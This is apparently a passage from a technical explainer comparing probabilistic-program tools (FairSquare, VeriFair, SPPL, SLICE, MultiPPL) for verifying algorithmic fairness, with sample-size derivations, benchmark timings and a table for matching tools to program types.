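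Defenders can reply that the tester has at least written the assumptions down. A critic who doubts that women average 10 years' experience can easily change the number and run the check again. This reply works well against doubts about particular numbers, but it is weaker when the model leaves something out. The job-offer model assumes that men and women attend equally good colleges, and varying the experience figures would not reveal a mistake in that assumption.

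It also matters who writes the population model. Bastani and colleagues point out that a tester can fit one to data, but an employer checking its own program might be tempted to choose a flattering one. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, suggest that a government agency could publish a model, perhaps based on census data, and that organisations making important decisions by algorithm would have to test their programs against it. That would make it harder to choose a flattering model. But a hiring program assesses only applicants, who may differ from the population in the census, and Albarghouthi and colleagues warn that a program may be fair for one pool of applicants and unfair for another. An employer would probably still need to adjust the public model using its own application records, and to publish the adjustments so that others could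 check them.

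## Choosing between exact and approximate tools

FairSquare, VeriFair and SPPL all check whether a fairness ratio exceeds 1 − ε, but they accept different programs and offer different guarantees. A tester's choice depends mainly on the decision program's internal structure and on whether the tester can inspect it.

### How each tool reaches a verdict

FairSquare turns the question into one about volume. Each random draw in the population model is a dimension, so every possible applicant is a point and the applicants the program hires form a region. The probability of a hire is the volume of that region, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. The weighted volume of a box is easy to calculate because it is the product of one probability per dimension.

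Albarghouthi and colleagues therefore fill the region with boxes. They use an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, to look for a box that lies wholly inside the region and doesn't overlap any earlier box. The boxes' combined weight is a lower bound on the true probability. Filling the space outside the region in the same way gives an upper bound. If the boxes inside weigh 0.40 and those outside weigh 0.55, for example, the probability lies between 0.40 and 0.45. FairSquare adds boxes until both bounds on the fairness ratio fall on the same side of the threshold.

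FairSquare's bounds provably converge on the true value, so its verdict is certain, but it may take too long to arrive. In the preprint's tests, FairSquare ran for 15 minutes on a neural network with only three inputs and two hidden units, and established that the network's ratio was between 0.03 and 674.7. The boundary between high and low salaries slopes, and filling the space beside it takes a great many small boxes. When Bastani and colleagues later ran FairSquare on the same problem, it reached a verdict in about seven minutes, but it still timed out when they replaced the independent population model with either Bayesian network.

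VeriFair runs the decision program on randomly generated applicants and counts the favourable decisions. It estimates each group's rate with a margin of error and stops once no error within those margins would change the verdict. The user sets the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, which Bastani and colleagues put at 10⁻¹⁰. VeriFair doesn't examine the program's code, so it works on any program it can run often enough. It could also monitor real applicants as they arrive, without a population model, but an unfair program might then be in use for some time before VeriFair detected the problem.

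SPPL calculates the ratio itself, so the tester can compare one result with several tolerances. A ratio close to the threshold takes no longer to compute than any other. FairSquare and VeriFair slow down as the ratio approaches the threshold, and neither stops if the ratio equals the threshold.

### What sampling costs

The job-offer example from the previous section shows how much the threshold matters when sampling. The program makes an offer to 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women, a ratio of 0.864. Suppose a tester didn't know these rates and wanted a verdict with a one in ten billion chance of error.

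Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that an estimated rate is off by more than a margin t after n samples:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| > t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

There are two rates to estimate, so each gets half of the permitted error, 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Setting the right-hand side equal to that and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(4 \times 10^{10})}{2t^2} \approx \frac{12.2}{t^2}$$

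We can be certain that the program passes the 0.80 threshold only if it would still pass with the women's rate t lower and the men's rate t higher. If the estimates equal the true rates, (0.845 − t) / (0.978 + t) must be at least 0.80. The same reasoning applies to the other thresholds, with the signs of t reversed for 0.90, where the program fails.

| Threshold | Verdict | Largest margin t | Samples per group |
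|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Pass | 0.0349 | About 10,000 |
| 0.85 | Pass | 0.0075 | About 218,000 |
| 0.90 | Fail | 0.0184 | About 36,000 |

Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 multiplies the work by more than 20. Requiring a much smaller chance of error adds little work, because that chance enters the formula only through a logarithm. Even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of error, a threshold of 0.85 would still require about 53,000 samples per group.

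Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the tester fixes n in advance, which is impractical when the ratio is unknown. Checking the result after every sample and stopping at the first clear answer would raise the probability of a wrong answer, because each check is another chance for error. VeriFair uses an adaptive inequality that has a wider margin but remains valid no matter when sampling stops. Applying its formulas to this example gives about 17,000 samples per group for the 0.80 threshold and 330,000 for 0.85.

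### The 2021 fairness tests

Saad and colleagues timed all three tools on the 15 decision-tree tasks described earlier, using one computer. These are five of the results, in seconds:

| Tree | Population model | FairSquare | VeriFair | SPPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT4 | Bayes Net 2 | 6.2 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| DT14 | Independent | 2.7 | 105 | 0.03 |
| DT16 | Bayes Net 1 | 12.3 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| DT44 | Bayes Net 1 | 264.1 | 19.8 | 0.09 |
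| DT44 | Bayes Net 2 | Timed out | 20.1 | 0.09 |

SPPL took between 0.01 and 0.12 seconds on each of the 15 tasks. It was 19 to 3,500 times faster than VeriFair, and 83 to 2,934 times faster than FairSquare on the 14 tasks that FairSquare finished.

Saad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose problems that SPPL targets. That is a reasonable way to test a specialised tool, but the speedups don't cover the other 24 cases in the FairSquare benchmark, which SPPL can't express.

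The largest speedups also need some qualification. Saad and colleagues considered the comparison fair because all three tools are written in Python, but VeriFair spends its time running the benchmark program repeatedly, and Python runs programs slowly. The 3,500-fold speedup came from the DT14 task with the independent population model. Bastani and colleagues had already rewritten that task in C++, a faster language, which cut VeriFair's time on their computer from 120 seconds to 0.40 seconds.

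SPPL's 2021 times probably leave out some of its work too, namely translating these programs. Wu, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)*, timed translation separately from the fairness calculation, and for most of the trees the 2021 times are close to those for the calculation alone. On the DT14 task, translation took 0.153 seconds and the calculation 0.024. With translation, SPPL's total of 0.18 seconds isn't far from the 0.40 seconds of the C++ version of VeriFair, though the computers were different.

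SPPL still has an advantage for a tester who asks many questions about one model, because it translates the program only once. The tester can try a new tolerance or definition of "qualified" by running another query. Changing a number in the population model, such as women's average experience, generally requires translating the program again.

Exactness adds little to a single pass-or-fail verdict, because an approximate tool's error rate of one in ten billion is far smaller than the risk of a mistake in the population model or a misprint in the results. SPPL's more useful advantage is that it reports the ratio, so the tester can see whether a program passed narrowly or by a wide margin.

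### Tests against general-purpose tools

PSI is a general exact solver that converts a program into a mathematical formula and simplifies it with computer algebra. It accepts many programs that SPPL rejects. SPPL could express only 14 of 21 benchmarks from the original PSI paper. But when PSI can't fully simplify a formula, its answer contains unsolved integrals that a user can't easily turn into a number.

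Saad and colleagues compared SPPL with PSI on eight problems, most of them with several data sets. SPPL solved all eight. PSI gave complete answers to three, on which SPPL was 3, 35 and about 3,600 times faster. On the others, PSI ran out of memory, reported errors or left unsolved integrals. PSI's running time was also erratic, ranging from 2.75 to 470 seconds on a clinical-trial problem depending on the data, while SPPL's barely changed.

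The form of a problem can favour one solver, though, and a change that lets SPPL solve a problem can make it much harder for PSI. Some of PSI's benchmarks break SPPL's restrictions, so the SPPL versions replace some continuous choices with finite ones. Wu and colleagues ran PSI on both forms. PSI solved the original clinical-trial problem in 1.9 seconds but exceeded the two-minute limit on the modified one, which SPPL solved in 17.9 seconds.

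Saad and colleagues also compared SPPL with BLOG, an older probabilistic language, on rare events. BLOG used rejection sampling, which estimates a probability by counting how often an event occurs in random runs. SPPL calculated each probability in under 2 milliseconds. For an event with a probability of about one in two million, BLOG's estimate took 180 seconds to settle. For two others, with probabilities of about three in a million and three in a hundred million, it didn't settle in the time allowed. Rejection sampling is a weak baseline here because other sampling methods are designed to generate more of the rare cases, though they usually need more expertise to set up.

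### SLICE and other newer tools

SLICE, a tool that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, converts a program with continuous variables into an equivalent one with only finitely many values. For example, the job-offer program uses years of experience only to check whether they exceed five, so SLICE could replace a woman's experience with a two-way choice, "five years or less" with probability 0.159 and "more than five" with probability 0.841. College rank would become a similar choice between the top five and everything else. Wu and colleagues prove that the new program gives the same probabilities for any yes-or-no question. An exact solver for discrete programs, such as Dice, can then compute those probabilities.

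The difficult part is finding every threshold that matters, because a program may pass a value through several functions before comparing it with a threshold. SLICE traces each value through the program and collects the thresholds automatically. It also accepts some programs that SPPL excludes, because it allows unbounded recursion, in which a function may call itself any number of times. If such a program has finitely many distinct states, the tool Storm can compute the exact answer. One example had 268,878 states, which took 80 seconds to generate and 4.7 seconds to analyse.

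SLICE has its own restrictions. It doesn't support arithmetic, so it can't handle the squares and logarithms that SPPL accepts, and like SPPL it can't compare two continuous variables with each other. On programs that both tools accept, it is usually faster. Wu and colleagues ran both on the FairSquare trees and on much larger ones, with these results for Bayes Net 2:

| Tests in the tree | SPPL, including translation (seconds) | SLICE with Dice (seconds) |
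|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 44 | 1.48 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 6.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 35.8 | 6.2 |
| 2,000 | 79.6 | 35.1 |
| 5,000 | Error | Timed out |

SLICE is about 16 times faster than SPPL on a tree with 200 tests but only about twice as fast on one with 2,000. Most of SLICE's slowdown comes from its conversion step, which takes about seven times as long when the tree doubles from 1,000 tests to 2,000, while SPPL's time roughly doubles. At 5,000 tests, SPPL exceeded a limit on nested function calls and SLICE exceeded the two-minute time limit. With Roulette as its discrete solver instead, SLICE was slower than SPPL on the trees with 200 or more tests.

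Exact and approximate inference can also be combined in one program. Saad and colleagues suggested doing this by embedding SPPL in a more expressive language. Stites, Li and Holtzen (2025), in *Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming*, pursued the same idea with a different exact system, based on Dice. Their language, MultiPPL, lets the user write some parts of a program for exact discrete inference and others for sampling. They prove that the combination represents the intended distribution, which takes some care. For instance, if the exact part conditions on an event, MultiPPL must reweight each sample by the probability of that event given the sample.

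The benefit of mixing exact inference with sampling varies. One test estimated the probability that a data packet had passed through each of 36 routers. Mixing the methods cut the total error from 0.309 with sampling alone to 0.055, while the time for 1,000 samples rose from 0.28 to 1.17 seconds. On a medical model called ALARM, the error fell from 1.17 to 0.36, but the time rose 33-fold. With that much extra time, sampling alone should cut its error nearly sixfold, to about 0.2, which is better than the mixture. With 81 routers, the fully exact version took 41 seconds and the mixture took 81 seconds.

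Pluck, a 2025 language for discrete programs, offers both exact and approximate inference. Its co-authors include Mansinghka, who helped create SPPL, and Armando Solar-Lezama, who helped create VeriFair.

### Large neural networks

Bastani and colleagues tested VeriFair on two neural networks with about 16 million parameters in total. One classified whether a sketch showed a dog. The other, the population model, generated dog sketches in the style of people from the United States or from other countries. VeriFair checked whether the classifier recognised dogs drawn in the two styles at similar rates.

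With a tolerance of 0.15 and an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and finished in 10 to 12 minutes (the paper gives both 606 and 697 seconds). The classifier failed the fairness test because its ratio was about 0.59. When the authors moved the threshold to 0.60, just above that ratio, VeriFair took 84 hours. With the threshold at 0.59, it had no answer after 96 hours.

This result shows that a statistical guarantee can extend to a large network, but the result is narrower than an exact one about a decision tree. It concerns sketches generated by the second network, which may differ from those people draw. Nobody can read a generative network and question its assumptions one at a time, as a critic can with a short population model. The guarantee also covers only average rates. If the classifier had a serious fault affecting one sketch in a million, 28,000 samples would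 have about a 3% chance of including an example.

SPPL could find the probability of such a rare fault in a decision tree because every path through the tree corresponds to a box, and SPPL accounts for all of them. A large neural network has no comparable description of manageable size, because it divides its possible inputs into an enormous number of regions with sloping edges. Such regions were already a problem for FairSquare with two hidden units.

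One workaround is to train a small decision tree to imitate the network and check the tree instead. But an exact result about the tree may not hold for the network. Suppose the tree hires 10% of men and 9% of women, a ratio of 0.90, and the network's decisions differ from the tree's for only about 2% of applicants in each group. In the worst case, the network hires 12% of men and 7% of women, a ratio of 0.58. The tester would also need to know how often the decisions differ, and for a large network, finding that out generally requires sampling.

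### Matching the tool to the program

The guarantees in this table all depend on an accurate population model.

| Decision program | Suitable tool | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that tests one attribute at a time | SPPL | Exact ratio, apart from rounding |
| Large decision tree or recursive program, without arithmetic | SLICE with Dice or Storm | Exact probabilities, apart from rounding |
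| Small scoring rule or very small neural network | FairSquare | Certain verdict, if it finishes |
| Large neural network, or a program whose code is unavailable | VeriFair | Verdict with a chosen chance of error, if it finishes |
| Program with a complex discrete part and a continuous or unbounded part | MultiPPL | Estimate, with no fixed limit on the error |
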